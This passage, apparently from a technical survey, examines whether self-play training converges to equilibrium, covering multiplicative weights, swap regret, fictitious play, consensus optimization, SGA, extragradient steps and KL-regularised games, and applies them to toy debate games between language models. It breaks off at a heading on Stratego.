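From (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with ε = 0.1, the first step shrinks the product by about 0.05%. Halving ε cuts the shrinkage per step to a quarter, but a lap then takes twice as many steps, so the shrinkage per lap only halves. Cheung proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, any constant step size up to 1/4 eventually drives play to the boundary, where at least one probability is close to zero. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) independently found this drift in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*.

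Some of the vanishing choices come back. Cheung also shows that, when a two-player game has a single equilibrium and it is fully mixed, small enough steps make at least two probabilities fall below any threshold and recover above a fixed level, infinitely often. The proof assumes that each player sees the payoff of every choice, including those it almost never makes. A neural network usually learns from the moves it samples, so it might take a very long time to return to a move with a probability of one in a billion.

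The average remains useful despite the drift. Taking logarithms of the update and adding up the rounds gives a bound on how much any one choice could have earned, and hence on the exploitability of the average strategy:

exploitability of x̄ ≤ ln(1/p_min)/(εT) + ε/2,

where p_min is the smallest starting probability. From (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), after 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.051. Longer training can't bring it below 0.05, because the second term doesn't depend on T. The best step for 10,000 rounds is about 0.017, which also brings the bound down to 0.017. Cheung notes that when the step stays constant, arguments of this kind leave open whether the average converges at all.

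### Identical players and swap regret

The most favourable result about the strategies themselves depends on the two players being identical, which sharing the weights ensures. It uses swap regret, a stricter form of regret that compares a player's winnings with what the player would have won under the best rule for replacing each choice with another, such as "whenever you played rock, play paper instead".

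Ordinary regret and swap regret differ greatly in the earlier example of a player that plays only rock for a third of training, then only paper, then only scissors. Every fixed strategy breaks even against this sequence, so ordinary regret is zero. Replacing each move with the one that beats it would win every round, so swap regret is T. A learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than T can't keep cycling this way.

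*Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, by Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, proves this for almost all symmetric zero-sum games, meaning that the exceptional payoff tables have zero volume among all antisymmetric tables. If two players start from the same strategy and use the same algorithm, and its swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, they are close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

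The proof starts from the classical fact that low swap regret brings average joint play to a correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by using a rule to replace its own choices. Paes Leme and colleagues show that almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one correlated equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium, so the two players choose independently, each following some strategy y.

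In each round t, identical players both use the strategy xₜ, so the average record is the average of the products of xₜ with itself. If that average approaches the product of y with itself, the variance of xₜ over the run must go to zero, because variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Nearly all the strategies are therefore close to y.

The last iterate may still be far from equilibrium. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that an algorithm could play arbitrarily in a vanishing fraction of rounds and still have low swap regret, so no proof that the last iterate is near equilibrium can rely on swap regret alone. This matters little in practice, because a checkpoint picked at random from a long run is near equilibrium with a probability that approaches one as the run gets longer. The developer needs to store and deploy only that checkpoint.

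The identical start is essential. With the Blum–Mansour algorithm, which has low swap regret, players converge in rock-paper-scissors only if they start identically. For plain gradient steps near an equilibrium, however, sharing the weights does not affect stability, as the previous section showed.

But ordinary self-play doesn't have low swap regret. With multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, Paes Leme and colleagues found that each matching pair of moves made up 12.0% of the average record and each mismatched pair 10.5%, where equilibrium requires 11.1% for both. They also prove that a rule that ignores the order of past rewards can't have low swap regret in all games. This applies to multiplicative weights and every other rule that depends only on reward totals. The Blum–Mansour algorithm avoids this limit by running a separate learner for each possible choice, which is easy with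 three moves but hard when the choices are all the arguments a language model could write.

The theorem also fails for games with two roles, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. With only two choices per player, swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret, so any algorithm with low ordinary regret already meets the stricter requirement, and the cycles remain. The same could happen to a debate network that learned separate strategies for speaking first and second.

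### Getting a network to play its average

Ordinary self-play guarantees only that the average of the checkpoints' strategies is good, so the developer needs a way to play that average. Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't work, as the first section explained, and the error can be large. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that a debater lies, and one checkpoint lies in half of its debates while another lies in one of every 10,000. A player that picks one of the two checkpoints at random for each debate lies 25% of the time, but a network with the average of their weights lies about 1% of the time.

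Defenders of plain self-play can reply that a second network could imitate the first network's average strategy. The developer saves moves from the whole run and trains the second network to predict them. The usual prediction loss is lowest when the second network matches how often the first made each move in each situation, and those frequencies are the average strategy. The second network can still make errors, especially in situations that rarely came up.

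The second network can also serve as the opponent. In 2016, Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play, which adapts fictitious play, one of the oldest procedures for solving games, to neural networks. One network learns the best reply to the opponent's average play, while another tracks the average of the first network's past replies by imitating them. Training against an average of the past is not quite plain self-play, but it is the most direct way to apply the theorems about averages. Its usefulness depends on how quickly the average improves.

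### Fictitious play and Karlin's conjecture

In fictitious play, each player assumes the opponent will keep playing each move as often as in the past, and plays the best reply to that mixture. George Brown proposed the procedure in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that the average strategies approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works through rock-paper-scissors when both players open with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 9 rounds the counts are 1, 3 and 5, and the best reply to this mixture wins 2/9 per round. After 900 rounds the best reply wins only 0.022 per round. At the end of each full cycle, the exploitability of the average strategy has fallen to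 2/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds played.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at the rate t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof implies a far weaker bound. If each player has ten choices, that bound is t^(−1/18), and at that rate cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues confirmed Karlin's rate for identical players in their generalised rock-paper-scissors games, however the players break ties. If M is the total that the best single choice would have earned so far, then M rises by at most a constant each time the players change moves, and they then repeat the new move for a number of rounds roughly proportional to M. After K such runs, M is of order K and the number of rounds, T, is of order K², so regret is of order √T.

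Their gradient descent result, mentioned in the first section, rests on the same pattern. A large enough step sends the strategy to a single pure move after one update, and from then on gradient descent behaves much like fictitious play. This is why the theorem needs large steps. Whether the √T bound holds for smaller constant steps is still open. The pattern also means that nearly all the strategies that make up the good average are pure moves, each of which has an exploitability of 1 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

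Karlin's conjecture is false in general. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong form of it in 2014, but their counterexample required an adversary to break ties in the worst possible way. Wang found a counterexample without this requirement, a game with ten choices in which no ties occur after the first round and the error of the average shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

Wang's game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players circle within one copy, then move to the next. In a single copy the runs would keep getting longer, so M would rise more and more slowly. The links between the copies cancel this slowdown, and each time the players return to a copy, they play as if fictitious play had just started. The kth visit lasts about k² rounds and adds about k to M. After k visits, the number of rounds t is about k³ and M is about k², so the exploitability is about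 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices in which the exploitability of the average falls at the rate t^(−1/k), up to constant factors. They verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Each game after the first contains the previous one as a block and adds 2k + 1 choices. One of these ends a stretch of play inside the old block, and the others restore the conditions for a new stretch.

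| k | Choices per player | Rate | Extra rounds for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |

These games are all symmetric, and after a prescribed first move both players always have the same unique best reply. They therefore make identical moves throughout, as a shared network would, so sharing weights offers no protection. The players also find exact best replies every round, which a neural network can only approximate.

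On the other hand, Abernethy and colleagues designed their games to make convergence slow. Play still converges at Karlin's rate in generalised rock-paper-scissors, a purely cyclic game. They list which features of a game guarantee that rate as an open question, so nobody yet knows whether debate has them.

A different choice of step size may avoid the slowness. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest reply a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight that makes the new average least exploitable, subject to a small minimum. Without the minimum, the method can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors. Starting from rock, the average moves to one third rock and two thirds paper, against which paper and scissors are equally good replies. If the tie goes to paper, the best weight is zero and the average stops changing.

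With the minimum in place, Markakis and Santorinaios prove that exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T. The constant depends on the game and could be very large, but in their experiments on random games it grew only about as fast as the number of choices. Their method requires computing the exploitability of every candidate average. This takes a few multiplications for a small payoff table, but for a debate network each measurement would require training a new attacker.

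## The view that the update rule must be corrected

The average strategy can approach equilibrium very slowly, and playing it takes a second network. The second view is that the developer should instead change the training step so that the network itself approaches equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, the part of the derivative matrix called A makes training rotate, and a suitable correction turns some of that rotation into motion toward the equilibrium. Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) do this with second derivatives. Optimistic and extragradient steps have a similar effect using a second gradient.

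### Two corrections for one network

Plain self-play moves θ along v. Consensus optimization, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed for GANs, moves it along

v − γ(S + A)ᵀv,

where γ is a positive number. The vector (S + A)ᵀv is the gradient of ½|v|², so the new term reduces the length of v while the first term still raises the player's payoff. In the original version with two networks, both players pay the same penalty, ½γ times the squared length of their joint gradient. This gives them a common interest, hence the name. Mescheder and colleagues also tried minimising the penalty alone, but it worked badly. The length of v can have a local minimum where v is not zero, and v can be zero at points that plain training would rightly leave.

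Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, introduced SGA, which keeps only the antisymmetric part of the correction and moves θ along

v − λAᵀv.

Because Aᵀ = −A, this equals v + λAv. The name comes from symplectic geometry, the mathematics of classical mechanics, where this kind of rotating motion conserves energy.

Both methods were designed for separate players. If two copies of a network start with the same weights, the two-player formulas give each copy exactly the updates above, so one network is enough.

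Because SGA leaves out S, its correction is always at right angles to v (vᵀAᵀv = 0). A small SGA step therefore improves the payoff against the frozen copy at the rate |v|², just as a plain step does. Letcher and colleagues warn that SGA may move a player against its own interest when several players have separate parameters, but with one shared network this can't happen to first order.

SGA also creates no new rest points. Its update is (I + λA)v, and I + λA is always invertible because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so the update is zero only where v is zero. Consensus optimization multiplies v by I − γ(S + A)ᵀ, which is not invertible where 1/γ is an eigenvalue of S + A. Training can stop at such a point even if v is not zero there.

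Neither method needs the full derivative matrix, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. Software can multiply the matrix by a vector with one more backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. Consensus optimization takes one extra pass, through the calculation of |v|². SGA as published takes two, one for (S + A)v and one for (S + A)ᵀv. The correction is half the difference between these two products. In a symmetric zero-sum game, SGA needs only one extra pass because A contains only the cross derivatives. If v is held constant, Aᵀv is the gradient of v·∇₁f(θ, y) with respect to the opponent's parameters y.

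The program must keep the copy frozen while it computes v, but differentiate through the copy in the second pass. If the copy stays frozen in both passes, the correction contains only Sv and does not counteract rotation.

### What the corrections do to rotation

In the two-parameter rotation game, S is zero and v = Aθ, with A² = −I, so the two corrections are the same when γ = λ. The update is then Aθ − γθ, and its eigenvalues are −γ ± i. For any positive γ, small enough steps now spiral into the equilibrium.

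These are also the eigenvalues of the same game with a distance penalty of strength a = γ, so the earlier table applies. But a distance penalty pulls towards the origin even if the equilibrium is elsewhere, whereas both corrections are zero wherever v is zero, so they don't move the equilibrium.

If the network rotates at speed ω, the correction pulls it inward with strength λω². Halving the speed cuts the pull to a quarter, so the correction has very little effect on slow cycles.

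In the toy debate game, suppose the network has three adjustable scores, for alert, unguarded and lying play, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. If unguarded debaters beat alert ones by a margin c, the speed of rotation at the equilibrium is √3c/(2 + c)². This speed is 0.19 at c = 1, where the game is rock-paper-scissors, and 0.039 at c = 0.1. With λ = 1 and steps of 0.1, halving the distance to equilibrium takes about 200 steps at c = 1 but about 4,700 at c = 0.1.

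A larger λ would help with the slow cycle, but a real network rotates at many speeds at once. At speed ω, steps must be smaller than 2λ/(1 + λ²ω²). If λ is 25, which suits the slow debate cycle, steps must be below 0.0008 in a direction that rotates at speed 10.

### The convergence theorems

Let δ be a small displacement from a rest point. Under consensus optimization with very small steps, |δ|² changes at the rate

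2δᵀSδ − 2γ|(S + A)δ|².

At a local Nash equilibrium, S does not push outward in any direction, so the first term is never positive. The second term is negative unless (S + A)δ is zero. Every small displacement therefore shrinks if S + A is invertible. Mescheder and colleagues use this to prove that consensus optimization converges to a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough. They also prove that a larger γ reduces the ratio of rotation to pull, which had forced plain training to take tiny steps because it was high.

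Neural networks usually violate the condition that S + A is invertible. In the softmax example, adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the strategy, so S + A maps that direction to zero. This kind of redundancy is harmless because the proof extends to a continuous set of equivalent equilibria, as Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) note in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*

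Letcher and colleagues prove a similar theorem for SGA. It also requires that S not push outward in any direction and that S + A be invertible. In addition, λ must be positive and less than 4/κ, where κ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. Any positive λ works if the pull is equally strong in every direction, since κ is then zero, or if there are only two parameters. In a large network, κ matters and is hard to measure.

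Both theorems apply only when training is already near an equilibrium, and that equilibrium may be only local, so a very different strategy might still beat it.

### Points that attract training when they should not

The two methods differ most clearly in a game without rotation. Let θ be a single number and let the payoff be f(x, y) = ¼x² − ¼y². Then v = 0.5θ, S = 0.5 and A = 0. Zero is the worst strategy for each player, because every other strategy beats it, and plain training correctly moves away from it. With γ = 3, the consensus update is

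0.5θ − 3 × 0.5 × 0.5θ = −0.25θ,

so training converges to zero. SGA has nothing to correct because A is zero, and it moves away from zero at the same rate as plain training. The example adapts one from Balduzzi and colleagues, who conclude that consensus optimization can fail even when the task is just to maximise a single function.

When there is no rotation, consensus optimization replaces each eigenvalue s of S with s − γs². This strengthens inward pulls, where s is negative, and reverses the strongest outward pushes, those where s is greater than 1/γ. In the example, the limit on γ is 2.

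Training can also stop where v is not zero. In one game of pure skill, the rating is r(θ) = θ + ln cosh θ, which rises with θ everywhere. Then v = 1 + tanh θ, and with γ = 2 the consensus update is v(1 − 2v′). A network that starts at a very negative θ improves until it reaches θ = −0.88, where v′ = ½ and the update is zero. It stays there, although v is still 0.29 and any larger θ would beat it.

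Mescheder and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that consensus optimization can introduce such spurious points of attraction. They think this is usually harmless in simple examples but could be a problem in deep neural networks.

SGA can converge to a bad strategy when a slight outward push is combined with strong rotation. If 0.05(|x|² − |y|²) is added to the payoff of the rotation game, every other point beats the origin. Plain training spirals away from the origin, but SGA with λ = 1 has eigenvalues −0.9 ± 1.1i and spirals into it, as it does for any λ above 0.1.

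Balduzzi and colleagues therefore added a rule for choosing the sign of λ. The program first checks whether a plain step would make v shorter or longer. A shorter v suggests a stable rest point nearby, and a longer v an unstable one. It then chooses the sign of λ so that the correction changes the length of v in the same direction. In the notation used here, λ has the sign of

−(vᵀSv) · (Aᵀv)ᵀ(S + A)ᵀv.

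Near the bad origin this makes λ negative, so SGA now moves away from it faster than plain training does. In practice the program adds a small positive constant before taking the sign, which slightly favours inward correction.

The same check can repair consensus optimization. If a plain step would lengthen v, the program adds the penalty's gradient instead of subtracting it, which makes the update in the first example 1.25θ. But the repaired method can be slow, because multiplying by S widens the gap between strong and weak pulls. With γ = 1, pulls of 1 and 0.01 become 2 and 0.0101, which almost doubles their ratio.

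The sign rule gives no guarantee at a point where S pushes outward in one direction and pulls inward in another. The earlier section on gradients described a game where such a point attracts plain training because of rotation, even though an opponent can beat a network frozen there. The point still attracts training under either correction, with any positive γ or λ. The corrections fix the rotation, but a developer would still have to test the final network against a trained attacker.

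### Using a past gradient or a look-ahead gradient

SGA can be interpreted without second derivatives. To first order, v + λAv is the gradient for the current network against a copy that has already taken a step of size λ.

The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, moves both players ahead. It takes a trial step to θ + ηv(θ), computes the gradient there, returns to θ and takes the real step with the new gradient. The optimistic gradient method instead estimates the next gradient from the last two, using each gradient twice and subtracting the previous one:

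θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(2vₜ − vₜ₋₁).

To first order, both methods move θ along v + ηSv + ηAv. The last term is SGA's correction, with λ equal to the step size. The term in S has the opposite sign from the one in consensus optimization, which *Adaptive Consensus Optimization Method for GANs* (Danisetty, Mylaram and Kumar, 2023) also shows by comparing update rules. So in a game without rotation, optimistic steps strengthen an outward push and aren't drawn to a player's worst strategy.

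The table compares the methods on the rotation game, starting at distance 1 and taking 100 steps of size 0.1.

| Method | Added to v, to first order | Work per step | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | nothing | one gradient | 1.64 |
| Consensus optimization, γ = 1 | −γSv + γAv | one gradient and a second-order pass | 0.00005 |
| SGA, λ = 1 | λAv | one gradient and one or two second-order passes | 0.00005 |
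| Extragradient | ηSv + ηAv | two gradients | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | ηSv + ηAv | one gradient, plus the stored previous one | 0.61 |

The methods that need less computation are slower here because their correction is only as large as the step. A longer trial step removes the difference. With a trial step of 1 and a real step of 0.1, extragradient also reaches 0.00005.

Ordinary momentum, which many optimisers use, isn't a substitute for correcting the update rule. It makes the parameters move like a heavy ball with friction, and such a ball spirals outward if it is always pushed sideways. Updating the players alternately helps a little. Mescheder and colleagues show that in a rotating game, two separate networks updated this way circle the equilibrium at a steady distance if the steps are not too large. One shared network can't use this method, because each update changes both players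 at once.

If each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, the last iterate of extragradient or optimistic updates converges to a Nash equilibrium, given exact gradients and small enough steps. This covers mixed strategies in a payoff table, including rock-paper-scissors. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) finds that extragradient and a penalty added to the game each turn divergence into convergence on a small rotating example. But payoffs are generally not concave in a neural network's weights, so the convergence guarantee doesn't extend to training one.

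### Experiments with image generators

Most experiments with consensus optimization and SGA used generative adversarial networks (GANs). These experiments test whether the methods can handle rotation in neural network training, but not in self-play.

Mescheder and colleagues first tested consensus optimization on the toy problem with eight clusters, where plain training failed to settle. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. With γ = 10, consensus optimization converged smoothly to all eight clusters within 20,000 steps. It also moved the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis, as expected from the theory.

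They then trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and faces from CelebA, using network designs known to be hard to train and leaving out batch normalisation, a common stabilising technique. The two players' losses fluctuated strongly under ordinary alternating training but stayed almost constant under consensus optimization. On CIFAR-10 they also compared inception scores, a standard automatic measure of image quality. Consensus optimization scored slightly higher than alternating training when the networks had three convolutional layers, and much higher when they had four.

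Consensus optimization worked poorly on the standard design with batch normalisation. It also became less stable in deeper networks, which Mescheder and colleagues attribute to gradients differing greatly in size between layers. That instability is a concern for language models, which are far deeper than the networks they tested.

Letcher and colleagues tested SGA on 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid, with six layers of 384 units in each network. Plain training produced only some of the clusters and later jumped from one to another. SGA learned all 16 within 8,000 steps. Choosing the sign of λ made SGA slightly faster, and consensus optimization did about as well. The researchers chose the learning rates from the results after 8,000 steps, so the comparison shows how well each method performs when tuned.

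Their other GAN experiment used data from a single 75-dimensional normal distribution, so there were no clusters to jump between. The distribution had variance 1 in every direction, which means all 75 eigenvalues of its covariance matrix were 1. A plain GAN learned one of them and barely learned the other 74. With SGA, it learned all 75 approximately, with values between 0.6 and 1.5.

Letcher and colleagues also compared SGA with optimistic steps on a simple rotating game, stopping each run after 250 steps. At its best learning rate, the optimistic method was faster, but it succeeded only for rates between 0.3 and 1.2, a much narrower range than SGA's. In a game with four players, SGA was faster at every rate they tried.

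A later experiment suggests that damping rotation may not have been the main reason the corrections helped with images. Danisetty and colleagues designed a method whose only second derivatives are in each player's own parameters. Without cross-derivative terms, it wouldn't stop the rotation game from spiralling outward. Yet on five image datasets, its inception scores matched or beat those of other second-order methods. Consensus optimization took about twice as long as their method on CIFAR-10.

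### Use in self-play and language models

No published work appears to have trained a language model through self-play with SGA or consensus optimization. In *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) replace SGA's second derivatives with a low-rank approximation that takes less computation. They developed it for two-player Nash games in general, not for self-play with language models.

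Researchers have used the methods that need only gradients more. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies extragradient steps to all the agents' networks, both those that choose moves and those that estimate the value of those moves. It also uses lookahead, which saves the weights, trains normally for a number of steps and then moves the weights part of the way back to the saved point. If the network starts at distance 1 from the equilibrium in the rotation game, 31 plain steps of size 0.1 take it almost exactly to the other side of the circle, and the midpoint between start and finish is only 0.09 from the equilibrium.

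For language models, most of this work concerns preference games, in which a model produces two responses and a judge picks the better one. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is the most direct application. It proves that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step. For the original game, without the penalty, it proves a slower, polynomial rate. It also implements the method with an ordinary training loss, which avoids solving a smaller optimisation problem at every step.

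In its language-model experiments, EGPO won more pairwise comparisons than the baselines after the same number of training epochs. This is encouraging, but a model can beat several known opponents and still lose to one trained to exploit it. The fast convergence result also depends on two remedies together, the look-ahead step and the penalty.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses optimistic steps in a similar game without the penalty. It proves a better bound on the duality gap, which is how much the two players could gain by deviating, but says the last iterate may not converge. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) extends optimistic gradient steps to multi-step alignment problems.

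Optimistic steps are also used in a related problem, training a model to be helpful while meeting safety constraints. This game isn't self-play, because one player is the model and the other sets the weight on each constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence when the method can adjust the probabilities of responses directly. According to the paper, the problem becomes harder when training adjusts a network's parameters instead, because the objective is then no longer concave.

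### Noisy gradients and extra cost

Self-play estimates v from a limited number of sampled games, and the corrections are sensitive to the resulting noise. Consensus optimization uses |v|², which is too large on average when computed from a noisy estimate of v. Mescheder and colleagues show that the excess in ½|v|² is the variance of a single sample's gradient divided by 2B, where B is the batch size. Training then reduces this variance as well as the length of v.

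In a game this can push the network the wrong way, because a player's gradients vary less when it always makes the same move than when it mixes moves. In rock-paper-scissors with softmax scores and one player's gradient from each game, the excess cancels a fraction 3/B of the correction near the equilibrium, where B is the number of games per batch. With a batch size of 64, which was enough in the image experiments, about 5% of the correction is lost. With one or two games per batch, the correction points away from equilibrium. A debate with hundreds of words and a single verdict gives a much noisier gradient, so it would need far larger batches. Subtracting an estimate of the variance removes the bias but not the noise.

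Second derivatives add another difficulty in reinforcement learning. Changing the weights also affects which moves the network samples, and differentiating the usual training loss twice misses part of this effect. Letcher and colleagues themselves say that second-order terms are hard to estimate in practice and call for methods that avoid them.

Extragradient steps avoid second derivatives, but noise affects them too. Suppose each gradient in the rotation game has an independent random error of typical size σ. A step of size η reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about η², while the noise adds about η²σ². The network therefore settles at a distance of about σ, however small the steps are. If the trial step is fixed at size 1, smaller real steps do bring the network closer to equilibrium. It settles at a distance of about 0.33σ for real steps of 0.1 and 0.10σ for 0.01.

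In penalised games, where the penalty itself pulls play inward, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* proves that noise doesn't change the rate of convergence. The noise does leave an error that grows with its variance.

The extra computation is also a deterrent. Vater and colleagues report that SGA outperforms plain gradient steps but takes considerably more computation. Extragradient needs a second set of games for the trial step, and *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* argues that these games are wasted because they don't contribute directly to the final update. Generating the games is often the part of training a language model this way that takes the most computation. Optimistic steps reuse the previous gradient and need no extra games, so they add the least computation.

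Standard optimisers complicate matters further. Language models usually train with Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's step and adds momentum. Danisetty and colleagues proved that their own method converges with RMSProp, a simpler optimiser without momentum, but could not prove it with Adam.

Nobody appears to have measured S and A for a language model in self-play, so a developer can't tell whether rotation is slowing training enough to justify correcting it.

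## The view that the game must be regularised

Consensus optimization and SGA change the update. A developer can instead keep the plain update and change the game by penalizing each player for deviating from a reference strategy. The penalty adds an inward pull to S, so training spirals in where it would otherwise circle, but the players are now solving a slightly different game.

### Why the penalised game has one equilibrium

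Take a game with an antisymmetric payoff table A, so that f(x, y) = xᵀAy for mixed strategies x and y. (The table is also the matrix of cross derivatives, so A keeps its meaning.) Let Ω(x) be a penalty, such as the squared distance from a reference strategy. The player now receives

f(x, y) − Ω(x) + Ω(y).

Each player's penalty Ω is added to the opponent's payoff, so the game stays symmetric and zero-sum. Its self-play gradient is v(x) = Ax − ∇Ω(x). Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use such games to decide which AI models suit a given prompt. They reverse the sign and call −Ax + ∇Ω(x) the self-play operator.

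They require Ω to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as ½κ|x|² for some positive κ. For any two strategies p and q with difference d = p − q,

(v(p) − v(q))·d = dᵀAd − (∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(q))·d ≤ −κ|d|².

The term dᵀAd is zero because A is antisymmetric, so the pull comes entirely from the penalty. This property is called strong monotonicity, and it allows only one equilibrium. If p and q were both equilibria, moving from either towards the other would gain nothing, so v(p)·d would be at least zero and v(q)·d at most zero. The left side above would then be at least zero, which requires p = q.

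Strong monotonicity also makes the last iterate converge. Let |d| be the distance from the current point p to the equilibrium q. With very small steps, |d|² falls at a rate of at least 2κ|d|², so the distance shrinks exponentially from any starting point. Training also converges with steps of finite size η if η is below 2κ/L², where L bounds how fast v can change. In the rotation game, κ = a and L² = 1 + a², which gives the earlier step-size limit of 2a/(1 + a²).

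The penalty also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to errors in the payoffs. Ma and colleagues prove that the penalised equilibrium moves by at most 1/κ times the change in the payoff table. Suppose 51% of users prefer one response to another. Without the penalty, the only equilibrium is to always give the first response, but if the estimate fell to 49%, it would be to always give the second. Now add a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even mixture, where the KL divergence of x from a reference ρ is the average of ln(x/ρ) over choices drawn from x. The same change in the estimate then lowers the first response's share only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

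The regularised equilibrium can be somewhat exploitable in the original game. At the penalised equilibrium z, no reply y gains once the penalties are counted, so f(y, z) ≤ Ω(y) − Ω(z). With a KL penalty of strength α, z's exploitability is therefore at most α ln(1/ρ_min), where ρ_min is the smallest probability the reference gives any choice. If the reference gives three choices equal probability and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.11. The bound can be useless for language models, because a reference model may give a long response a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰. Even with α = 0.01, the bound is then 3, which is more than anyone can win.

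In the toy debate game, where alert and unguarded debaters tie, this penalty with α = 0.1 and an even reference gives an equilibrium of 62% alert, 35% unguarded and 3% lying. The best reply to this mix is to be alert, which wins only 0.029 on average. The few remaining liars give alert debaters a small advantage over unguarded ones, so the penalised game, unlike the original, rewards debaters for staying able to expose lies.

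### An anchor in the rotation game

The earlier distance penalty pulled towards the origin, which was already the equilibrium. A developer usually doesn't know where the equilibrium is, so suppose the penalty pulls towards some other point c, the anchor. The self-play gradient is then

v(θ) = (θ₂, −θ₁) − a(θ − c).

Setting v to zero gives ac = aθ − (θ₂, −θ₁). The two vectors on the right are perpendicular, with lengths a|θ| and |θ|, so a|c| = √(1 + a²)|θ| by Pythagoras. The fixed point's distance from the equilibrium is therefore a/√(1 + a²) times the anchor's distance. For a = 0.1 the factor is about 0.1, so an anchor at distance 1 gives the network an exploitability of about 0.1.

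The developer can then move the anchor to the fixed point and train again. Each round shrinks the error by the same factor, so with a = 0.1 three exact rounds reduce it to about 0.001. A weaker penalty requires fewer rounds, but each one takes longer. In the table, each a has its best step size, and each round stops after closing 99% of the gap to its fixed point. The last two columns are for reducing the distance to equilibrium by a factor of 1,000.

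| Strength a | Fixed point, for an anchor at distance 1 | Steps per round | Rounds needed, at most | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 926 | 4 | 3,704 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 107 | 6 | 642 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 14 | 21 | 294 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 4 | 140 | 560 |

Another option is to keep the anchor and gradually weaken the penalty. The fixed point then moves towards the equilibrium, but the pull weakens and the steps must shrink with it. If a and the step size both fall in proportion to 1/√t, the error also falls only at that rate, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a million steps or more.

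### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned the idea into a general training rule, magnetic mirror descent. The next strategy maximises its expected payoff, minus α times its KL divergence from a reference ρ called the magnet, minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the current strategy πₜ. If q lists the payoff of each choice against the current strategy, the result is

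πₜ₊₁ ∝ (πₜ ρ^(αη) e^(ηq))^(1/(1+αη)).

Without the magnet (α = 0), this is the multiplicative weights rule, which circles in rock-paper-scissors. There is also a version for a network's weights, in which the anchor ζ is a stored set of weights:

θₜ₊₁ = (θₜ + ηvₜ + αηζ)/(1 + αη).

This is a plain self-play step followed by a move part of the way towards ζ.

Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most α/L², the last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium, and a measure of the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step. In the rotation game, with α and η both 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by exactly this factor, so 140 steps halve the distance. With an even magnet, the limit is called a quantal response equilibrium, in which better choices are more likely but every choice keeps some probability.

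The theorem covers payoff tables, and also games with many moves if the players write their strategies in a form that tracks whole sequences of moves. Neural networks choose each move separately. Sokota and colleagues found in experiments that the rule still converged in small games when moves were chosen this way. It was also competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker, whose guarantee covers only the average strategy. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) later proved a weaker guarantee for a policy-gradient method in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. Under this guarantee, some strategy produced during training comes close to the penalised equilibrium, but it may not be the last one.

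### Stratego

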